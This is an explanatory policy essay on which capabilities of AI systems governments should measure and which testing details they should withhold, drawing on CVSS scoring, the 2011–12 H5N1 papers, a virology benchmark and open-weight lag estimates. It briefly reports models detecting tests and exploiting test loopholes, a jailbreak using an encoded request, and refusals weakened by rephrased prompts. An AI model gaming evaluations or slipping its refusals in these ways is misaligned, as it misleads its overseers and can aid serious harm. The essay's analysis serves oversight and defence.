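# Which capability properties of AI systems governments should track, and which details they should keep private

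## The two decisions: what to measure and what to make public

Capability tracking is the work of finding out what AI systems can do. Governments have taken it up because some of those abilities are dangerous. A system that finds flaws in software helps engineers repair it, but also helps criminals break into it. A government that tracks capabilities has to decide which ones to measure and how much of the results to make public. One decision doesn't determine the other, since a ministry can measure a danger carefully without publishing the results, or fail to measure something that anyone could read about in a journal.

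A capability property is a measurable fact about what a system can do, or about the consequences of that ability, stated without explaining how to do it. A technical specific is a method, recipe, exploit (a working attack on a software flaw), prompt, test question or design detail that would help someone reproduce the capability or the harm. For example, "This model can break into a typical company network unaided" states a property, while the list of commands it typed is a specific. The obvious approach is to make properties public and keep specifics private, but people who work on the problem disagree about how well this works.

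### Models and tests

An AI model is a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data, and a general-purpose model can apply what it has learned to many tasks. Building a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, so few developers do it. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed threshold for parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or compute (the amount of calculation that training takes). By that definition, whether a model counts as frontier also depends on its tools, permissions and surroundings. The same model can do more with a web browser and a day to work than when it only answers questions, so any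 measurement applies to a particular set-up.

Nobody can yet determine what a model can do by inspecting its parameters, so people have to test it. An evaluation is an organised test of a model's abilities, and a benchmark is a standardised evaluation. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and scoring rules that a research community shares to compare models. The result is usually a number. In one competition that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

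Other evaluations need human subjects. The UK's AI Security Institute has people such as novices or computer science undergraduates use AI on potentially harmful tasks to measure uplift, which is how much better someone does with the AI system than with the other tools available. The method is still unsettled. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, has published a draft on how to run such studies and is taking public comments until 22 February 2027.

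A test score is sometimes poor evidence of a capability property, because it can overstate or understate what a system can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice, because real tasks are messier than test questions. The report also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

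A developer can test its own model at any point in training, but an outsider can test it before release only if the developer grants access or the law requires it. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a government can test one without permission, but only once it is available to everyone else too.

### The testing bodies

In the United States, a centre inside NIST does the civilian work. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The newest name matches an order of 29 September 2026, described by Dickey in *AI by any other name?*, that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella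 (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines Super Intelligence by reference to the existing statutory definition of AI, so the legal meaning is unchanged, and that several agencies still use both terms, sometimes on one web page. An "SI system" in a federal document of late 2026 is therefore any AI system, not necessarily a superintelligence in the usual sense of an intellect beyond the best human minds.

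NIST's page on the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tasks the centre with leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre works through voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI entered into theirs in August 2024, and the centre has since renegotiated them, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI entered into agreements on 5 May 2026. The newer agreements cover tests before and after release, and Digital Policy Alert noted in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) that developers may hand over versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. This matters for measurement because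 safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, and a tester who gets only refusals learns little about the model's underlying ability.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of cyber capability. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), drew attention to the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST.

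Britain centralises its testing in the AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading systems before and after launch. It too relies on the companies for early access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September 2026 that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models.

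### What governments are urged to track

The case for all this activity predates ChatGPT. Whittlestone and Clark made it in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), when the pressing examples were face recognition, deepfakes and biased software. They argued that governments kept being surprised by technologies that had been in development for more than a decade, and that convening a panel of experts after each surprise was too slow.

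They distinguished measurement from monitoring. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how well a system recognises faces. Monitoring means repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. They wanted governments to do both for systems already in use and for capabilities still in research, using benchmark scores, counts of published papers, and figures on who controls the talent, data and computing power that AI development needs. Governments can learn more by comparing these series than by looking at any one alone. If a government saw AI tools for attacking computers develop much faster than tools for defending them, it could fund defence before the gap did damage.

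They proposed that governments publicly rank AI systems on traits such as fairness, much as the Energy Star label rates appliances for energy use, so that buyers could choose better and companies would compete for the top places. They had a precedent in the 2018 Gender Shades project, which showed that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, after which IBM, one of the companies tested, updated its system. They expected some secrecy in security monitoring, part of which would draw on classified data or on confidential exchanges between companies and the state.

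Whittlestone and Clark said in a footnote that governments should examine what any ordinary customer could buy, and that their proposal did not call for privileged access to a company's internal work. But by 2026, US and British testers were examining models that no customer could buy yet. Governments learn more from this kind of access, but they also collect information they may not be free to publish.

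Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls for much more. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, asks whether governments that one day wanted to halt or slow AI development would still be able to. That depends largely on whether they learn of a dangerous model before training ends, while restraint is easiest. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), and governments can feasibly find and monitor clusters that large. But the finished model runs on a few GPUs. The parameters of the top open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no state has a way to prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

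The hardware barrier also falls over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Over three years, that compounds to a factor of 27 at the low end and 216,000 at the high end. A range this wide is hard to plan around, but even at the low end, a legal limit on training compute would allow much more capable models after three years than on the day it took effect.

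Barnett therefore wants governments to know about dangerous capabilities in advance, and above all about progress in automating AI research, since a harmless system might build a dangerous successor. At a minimum, developers would have to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. Further options are outside audits, staff interviews, and resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Governments would also follow progress abroad, and the United States and China might exchange updates on their internal capabilities and the locations of their large data centres. The reports would go to governments, and Barnett's reasons for wanting them do not depend on making them public.

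Barnett concedes that benchmarks often miss important abilities, that the study of how AI could cause a catastrophe is young, and that no reliable indicator comes before the point of no return. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, but one could equally conclude that such crude measurements can't justify costly rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as an "evidence dilemma", in which rules that come too early may entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Tracking is justified on either view, because better measurements would help a government tell which error it is closer to making.

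### Tracked or not, public or not

Whether a government tracks a fact and whether the public can learn it are separate questions, and together they give four combinations.

| | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked by a government | US assessments of Chinese open-weight models | Scores on the classified US cyber test |
| Not tracked by a government | Published research that no agency follows | A dangerous ability that a company has not reported |

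CAISI tested the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026, and NIST lists the assessments on its public news page. Britain's AI Security Institute went further in December 2025, summarising two years of test findings in a *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives transparency, public understanding and a more responsible debate as the reasons. Scores on the NSA's test, by contrast, come from a classified process, although officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

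Whittlestone and Clark were concerned that governments were not tracking public research. Papers on synthetic images and computer vision had been openly available for years, but governments made no systematic use of them. Public research is of little use to a government unless someone there has the job of reading it.

It is hard to give a clear example of a danger that is neither tracked nor public, because outsiders would not know of it. In 2025, the news site Transformer warned in *We need to know what's happening with AI* that a model able to help produce bioweapons could reach the market without the public or politicians knowing. It also cited a milder case, in which Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety test results. In the meantime, outsiders could not tell whether there had been any tests. Mandatory reporting of the kind Barnett proposes would bring such facts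 to a government's attention, but making them public would take a separate decision.

The grid sorts individual facts, so facts about the same model can belong in different cells. The AI Security Institute, for example, publishes trends but cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

### Three ways of not being public

Facts stay out of public view under different arrangements, and the practical difference lies in who can lift the restriction.

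A government classifies information by formally ruling that its release would harm national security. After that, only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it, until an authorized official declassifies it. The benchmarking process in Executive Order 14409 is classified.

Information held in confidence belongs to someone else. For example, a company shows officials an unreleased model, and they promise not to pass on what they learn. The order also allows developers to give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, under terms that cover confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The company can publish the information whenever it likes, but the agency needs the company's consent. A company may withhold information for commercial reasons alone, whether or not it would help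 anyone do harm.

Some documents are unpublished but not classified. CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, reported in September 2026 that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. The order uses the word "classified" for the benchmarks but not for the framework, so officials could presumably have published the framework immediately.

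In practice the reasons for secrecy overlap. techUK (2024), a British trade association, listed limits on proprietary, sensitive and national security information in its description of the UK institute's early tests. It added that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. This last reason concerns developers rather than attackers, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass or fail, and the score would no longer measure the model's capability.

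### The properties that could be discussed openly

Three properties of a dangerous capability matter to almost anyone who has to prepare for it. The first is spread, which includes both diffusion (how many actors, and which ones, can obtain the capability) and propagation (how far a harm travels by itself once released). The second is targetability, which is how well someone can aim the capability at chosen victims while sparing others. The third is defence availability, which covers whether protection exists, who has it and how long it takes to put in place.

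These properties are candidates for open discussion because people can state them without describing a method. Neither "five companies have a model that can do this" nor "a hospital needs six months to install the repair" gives an attacker a step to follow. The people with the most use for such statements, including hospital managers, legislators and water system operators, mostly hold no security clearance, so a classified briefing will not reach them. Some of the evidence is already public in papers, model releases and benchmark scores. But such statements can still help attackers. An attacker who learns that no defence exists yet may decide that an attack is worth the effort, and could use a sufficiently exact account of who lacks protection to choose targets.

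## Describing a danger without teaching how to cause it

A statement about a danger helps an attacker more as it gets more specific. Suppose a model finds previously unknown flaws in web browsers. Reporting this describes a capability property, and an attacker who reads it still has a whole browser to search. Adding that most of the flaws are in the code that draws fonts narrows the search to a small part of the program. A file that crashes the browser every time is a technical specific, and an attacker who has it no longer needs to search. The statement about fonts is harder to classify, because it contains no method but could still save an attacker weeks.

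A workable test for such cases is whether the statement would save a capable attacker time, money or failed attempts. The test assumes a capable attacker because an expert can use the hint about fonts and a novice mostly can't. Savings count only if they go beyond what that attacker can already get from journals, search engines and existing AI models, so a fact from a standard textbook saves nothing. The test includes failed attempts because dead ends take up much of the time and money spent on difficult technical work. For example, a note that four approaches don't work lets an attacker skip all four, even if it doesn't explain what does work.

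The test measures how much effort a sentence would save an attacker. Almost any informative sentence saves some, so whoever applies the test still has to decide how much is too much and weigh it against what defenders would gain from the same sentence. Estimating the saving also requires knowing the attack well, which leaves the judgement to specialists, who can disagree even after reading the same pages.

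### A severity score for software flaws

People who handle software flaws publish property statements every day, using a standard called the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS, which the US non-profit FIRST owns and manages, rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Analysts publish the score with a vector, a short string that records the choices behind it. According to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide*, the base score covers the qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and in every user's environment.

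The vector `AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H` describes a very serious flaw and scores 9.8. Each item, such as `AV:N`, is a field and its value, and FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* gives most values a numerical weight.

| Field and value | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AV:N | Attack vector, network: the attacker can strike from across the internet | 0.85 |
| AC:L | Attack complexity, low: the attack needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
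| PR:N | Privileges required, none: the attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
| UI:N | User interaction, none: nobody has to click on or open anything | 0.85 |
| S:U | Scope, unchanged: the damage stays inside the flawed component's own security boundary | Selects the formula |
| C:H | Confidentiality, high: the attacker can read everything the component holds | 0.56 |
| I:H | Integrity, high: the attacker can alter any of it | 0.56 |
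| A:H | Availability, high: the attacker can shut the component down | 0.56 |

The weights produce two sub-scores. Exploitability, which reflects how easy the attack is, is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. Impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.87, where 0.44 is 1 minus the weight of 0.56. The two add up to 9.76, which the standard rounds up to one decimal place, giving a score of 9.8. If a victim had to click on something, the user interaction weight would fall to 0.62 and the score to 8.8. If the attacker needed local access to the machine, the attack vector weight would fall to 0.55 and the score to 8.4.

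A hospital's network manager can use this string to decide how to protect the hospital's machines without knowing anything else about the flaw. Because the attack comes over the network, any affected machine reachable from the internet is in danger. Strong passwords won't help, since the attacker doesn't log in, and neither will training staff to avoid suspicious links. The manager has to install a patch, or take the machine off the network until one exists.

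The vector leaves out where in the code the flaw lies and what input triggers it, both of which an attacker needs. It also leaves out some information defenders need. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, stressed in *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* that the score measures severity, not risk, so users have to add their own information about exposure and threats. A flaw that scores 9.8 in a program with forty users may matter less than a flaw that scores 8.4 in a program that runs on every office computer.

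On its own, the vector passes the test easily. But an advisory also names the product, because defenders can't act without the name, and the two together save an attacker some work. If a flaw in a known program can be exploited over the network without a login, it is probably in the code that handles requests from users who haven't logged in, and a capable attacker will look there first. The attacker can also tell from the score that this flaw, among thousands, is worth the effort. The security community publishes the scores anyway because it has judged that defenders gain more than attackers do.

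FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification, now in version 4.0, adds a field for conditions that must already hold on the target to those listed in Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*. It also distinguishes passive from active user interaction and replaces the scope field with separate ratings for damage to the flawed system and damage to other systems. The base vector grows from eight fields to eleven, and none of the additions describes a method. A property statement can therefore become much more precise about consequences without coming closer to instructions for causing them.

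### How a statement without details can still help

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He then sorted these hazards by the form in which the information spreads.

A data hazard comes from specific technical data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Withholding the data deals with the hazard.

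An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He added that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to try it and succeed. Suppose, for example, that a project costs $10 million and will succeed if its goal is achievable, but the people considering it put the odds of that at one in ten. On average, they would have to fund ten such projects, at a total of $100 million, to get one success. Once someone else announces a success, even without technical details, the expected cost falls to $10 million.

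The fact that something can be done is a property by any definition, but revealing it can still help attackers. This is the most serious weakness in the distinction between properties and specifics. How much the fact helps them depends on how surprising it is. In 2026, attackers learn nothing new from another announcement that an AI system can find software flaws, because they already assume it. An announcement that someone has done what most experts thought impossible may help an attacker more than several pages of method. Anthropic and OpenAI had to weigh this in December 2026, when they announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography and withheld the methods.

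An attention hazard arises when publicity points people towards something that is already known. Bostrom argued that an adversary has to search through a vast number of possible ways to do harm, and that anyone who singles out the potent ones shortens that search. Defenders do this whenever they concentrate publicly on their worst weaknesses, and the better they choose, the more they help adversaries. The fact that information is already public is therefore a weaker reason for repeating it than it seems. A high CVSS score creates a small hazard of this kind, because it marks a software vulnerability as severe.

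Bostrom also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. He cited *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the Thatcher government tried to ban it. A visible black bar in a document reveals that something has been withheld, so a government can't avoid attention hazards simply by saying less.

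A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy. Bostrom mentioned, for instance, the processes and organisational structures that give one firm an advantage over another. A reviewer who looks only for formulas and code could miss such a hazard. An account of how a team divided up a dangerous project, what order it worked in and which specialists it hired might contain no technical detail and still save an imitator months of work.

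A signalling hazard comes from what a communication reveals about its sender. Bostrom's main case is a topic that attracts cranks, which serious scholars then avoid for fear of looking like cranks themselves. Something similar may happen with dangerous capabilities, though Bostrom did not discuss it. A company that announces a dangerous ability also advertises the strength of its model, so readers have some reason to wonder whether the announcement is a warning or a boast. (He listed a sixth form, the evocation hazard, in which a vivid presentation stirs up mental states that dry prose would not.)

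Bostrom catalogued these hazards but expressly declined to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. His typology therefore can't be used to decide whether a particular statement should stay private. In its terms, a policy of publishing properties and hiding specifics would control data hazards while accepting most idea and attention hazards in order to inform defenders.

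### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The US government tried exactly this policy on two scientific papers, and abandoned it within four months.

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it by 2012 had died. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each produced modified viruses that passed through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers commonly use ferrets as a model for people. Until then nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. Fouchier submitted his results to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

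The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed both manuscripts before publication. It recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the work, announced the recommendation on 20 December in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The recommendation did not bind the authors or the editors.

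In a January 2012 article in *Science*, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), board members wrote that their recommendation was unanimous and unprecedented in the life sciences. They thought that releasing the basic result without the methods would bring the most benefit for the least risk, because society could start preparing for a natural version of the virus without anyone learning how to build an artificial one.

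By then, NIH had announced in a press release that H5N1 had a greater potential to spread among mammals than scientists had believed. In Bostrom's terms, the government had accepted an idea hazard, which was large because the result was a surprise. It had a good reason to accept it, since health officials can't prepare for a danger they haven't heard of.

Laboratories that monitor flu in birds and people wanted to know which genetic changes to look for, but those changes were among the details the board wanted to remove, because they could also help an attacker. NIH had foreseen this problem and said the government was setting up a way to give secure access to people with a legitimate need.

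No mechanism for sharing the redacted details was ready in time. The World Health Organization brought 22 participants, including both lead researchers, to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012 to discuss how one might work. Somebody would have to decide who qualified to receive the details and which organisation was in charge. The details would then have to reach laboratories in many countries, under different laws, and remain confidential. The participants concluded that nobody could arrange this quickly enough, and agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers. Some also pointed out that the teams had used familiar methods, so knowledgeable scientists could work out whatever the editors cut. If they were right, redaction would have seriously hindered surveillance laboratories while barely slowing a capable attacker.

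Participants at the meeting preferred full publication, after a delay for public explanation and a safety review, but they were not unanimous. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, did not support the decision to publish in full.

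The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to communicate Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to communicate the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, after some scientific clarifications.

The majority's main reason was that the data were "not immediately enabling". As they read the revised papers, the changes described did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the details could improve surveillance and help officials choose vaccine strains. And they feared that other countries would see the United States as hoarding information about a disease circulating among those countries' own birds.

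The six dissenters read the same Fouchier manuscript and found it "immediately and directly enabling". They thought the modified viruses did spread through the air and appeared to be as pathogenic as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits, because natural viruses might evolve differently from laboratory ones, and too much attention to these particular changes could distract surveillance teams. Those teams also had no way to detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

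Both camps were applying roughly this test, but they disagreed about the size of the saving. The board did set its bar higher than "any saving at all". It supported open communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to pose a significant, near-term risk, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. A statement that spares an expert a few weeks would normally clear that bar.

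The board had new material to judge in March, so its vote was not simply the change of mind that people often describe. Fouchier and Kawaoka had clarified their results, and the board had seen unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild and received a classified security briefing. The board also kept the distinction between conclusions and methods, specifying that Fouchier's paper should not include further information that would enable someone to build a virus that was both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air between mammals. The case is therefore weak evidence that experts can't draw such a line, and much stronger evidence that a government which withholds specifics needs to have a working way to deliver them to defenders in place before a dispute begins.

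In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) accepted the recommendations and noted that the Dutch government was conducting its own review of Fouchier's work, over which the US government did not have sole say. *Nature* and *Science* published the full papers that May and June, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*. The board's majority and minority had agreed throughout that the government urgently needed a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate need for them. Later schemes that give different audiences different amounts of detail are attempts to create one.

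### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, applied this distinction to AI when it introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. The test measures how well a model can help troubleshoot virology experiments. SecureBio publishes the scores but withholds the questions.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the test was developed. Most earlier biology tests for AI covered textbook facts, but laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which researchers pick up from colleagues and rarely write down. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and almost six years on average. Sixty-eight of them drew on their own experience to write more than 500 questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited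 the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 221 with an image and 101 in text only, for a total of 322.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on sets of questions matched to their stated specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the matched sets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. The first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, so this ability had been on the market for about a year before anyone measured it.

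Scores have kept rising. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. The later GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Anthropic reported 57.4% for its Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 48.3% for its earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

These figures come from more than one tester, and SecureBio reports scores for the full test and for its text-only questions separately. Two scores are comparable only if they cover the same questions, and outsiders who can't see the questions can't rerun the test to check. One remedy is for a single body to run all the models with identical settings, as SecureBio does for its public dashboard, which covers nine companies and more than three years of models.

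The scores are easy to overinterpret. SecureBio points out that the test does not directly measure hazard, because every technique in it is standard and researchers use it daily for beneficial work. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio interprets the models' lead partly as a sign that they have absorbed the field's consensus better than any individual has. Its testers also found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and it is unclear which was right. Nor does a high score establish that a person with the model would succeed in a laboratory, which would take an uplift study with human subjects. Still, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* looked at three tests of this kind and found all but the VCT largely saturated, meaning that models' scores were too close to the ceiling to be informative.

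The questions are plainly technical specifics. Each one pairs a failed experiment with the experts' diagnosis, so the full set is a catalogue of failures and how to avoid them. Publishing it would also let developers train their models on the answers. The major laboratories share the test privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to an Anthropic document quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. SecureBio left a small part of virology out of the test because it considered the material too hazardous, so even someone who stole every question would not get it.

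Capability scores are properties, but a public ranking of models by their skill at virology helps an attacker choose which one to use. This saves little time for anyone who can spend an afternoon testing several models, and developers' safeguards may block dangerous requests anyway. But safeguards are easier to remove from an open-weight model, and a high score for such a model shows attackers where to find help that its developer can't withdraw. These risks are also why officials need the scores of open-weight models most.

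### Why the way of drawing out an ability is more sensitive than the result

To learn what a model can do, testers have to elicit its best performance by finding the right prompts, tools or extra training.

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, distinguish between findings about dangerous capabilities and the methods used to obtain them. Their document sets out research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They look for "areas of mutual interest", where even competitors gain from sharing information, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety. Some findings about dangerous capabilities qualify, since a company or country that discovers that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse may want to tell others so that they can deal with it. But methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system "could be sensitive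 to share".

The document gives no argument for this, but one follows from the test. An attacker who reads "This model can help plan a serious attack" still has to work out how to get that help. An attacker who has the prompt can skip that work, and the prompt may also work on other models, including some that their developers believed to be safe. A better elicitation method lets an attacker do more with the same model, and if the model is open-weight, no developer can fix it afterwards.

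This line is hard to keep to, even for people who endorse it. To show how testers miss things, the same passage of the *Singapore Consensus* describes a system that gave out bomb-making instructions when users put the request in a simple code, and it names the code. Other researchers had already published the trick, so naming the code revealed little, but it still told readers a way to elicit the instructions.

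Keeping the methods private makes it harder to interpret a model's failure on a test. Song and colleagues acknowledge that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability. When a tester reports that a model failed at a dangerous task, the cause may be the model's limits or the tester's lack of skill, and a reader who can't see the method can't tell which. A reported success is easier to believe, because one success is enough to show that the ability exists.

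Testers can narrow this gap by publishing how much effort they put into testing and withholding their prompts. In its assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio reported having a week's access to the model with the developer's biological content filter switched off. Three specialists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours questioning it by hand. They found that it usually refused dangerous requests but that changing how a prompt was constructed could weaken the refusals. They also disclosed that they had not systematically tried to break its safeguards. Sometimes the model declined a task and then gave away part of the answer. SecureBio printed one such reply with the dangerous objective and the correct answers replaced by descriptions in square brackets, so readers can see how the refusal failed without learning what the model disclosed.

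## Spread and targetability: who can use a capability, how far harm travels and whom it hits

Spread can mean diffusion among actors or propagation of the harm itself, and one can happen without the other. If anyone can download a model that writes convincing scam emails, it has diffused widely, but each email harms only the person it fools. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, has hardly diffused if only one intelligence agency holds it, but it could still reach millions of machines if it escaped.

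Diffusion and propagation call for different remedies. Export controls and customer vetting slow diffusion, but they do nothing about a worm that is already loose. Quarantines and barriers between networks can limit its propagation, though they don't change how many people have it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) uses "spread" to mean diffusion, since its subject is a Chinese company that had let anyone download a model with strong hacking skills. When NIH announced in 2011 that H5N1 could spread among mammals more easily than scientists had thought, it meant propagation.

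### Counting the holders

The simplest measure of diffusion is the number of developers whose models pass a fixed test. One such test is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Breaking into the whole network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July 2026 the British and American testing bodies gave the task to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the model completed it in one of ten attempts. Four closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters private, had already completed it, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). The two bodies wrote that such successes were "no longer exclusive to a small set of models".

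The count therefore rose from four to five, but only because the testers treated one success in ten as a pass. Kimi K3 would have failed if they had required five successes in ten. They also counted models rather than developers, and one developer may have several models. The simulated network has no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a pass shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended company, given a way in.

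A bare count also doesn't distinguish developers who control access to a model from those who give it away. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights within days of the test, after which anyone with enough hardware could run it. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers releasing highly capable open-weight systems. A government could write to those developers, but it has no list of the people who have downloaded their models.

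### How far open-weight models trail

Testers therefore also measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. They find the closed model that performed about as well as the new open one and count the time between the two releases.

That requires a common scale for models that took different tests. CAISI borrows one from exam design, with models as the students and test tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

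p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, that model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

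CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own test results suggested it was only two months behind. In the text of its technical paper, DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of software repair problems, DeepSeek's model scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. A developer can tune a model to public questions, even without meaning to, and can choose which results to publish. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any scores, so eight months is the more believable figure for general ability.

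The lag also varies by skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, level with a closed model from December 2025 in general ability but with one from February 2026 in hacking. Britain's AISI got similar results for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, which used both short tasks that test a single skill and long simulated attacks such as The Last Ones.

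| Open-weight model | Tester and test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
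| GLM-5.2 | AISI, long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

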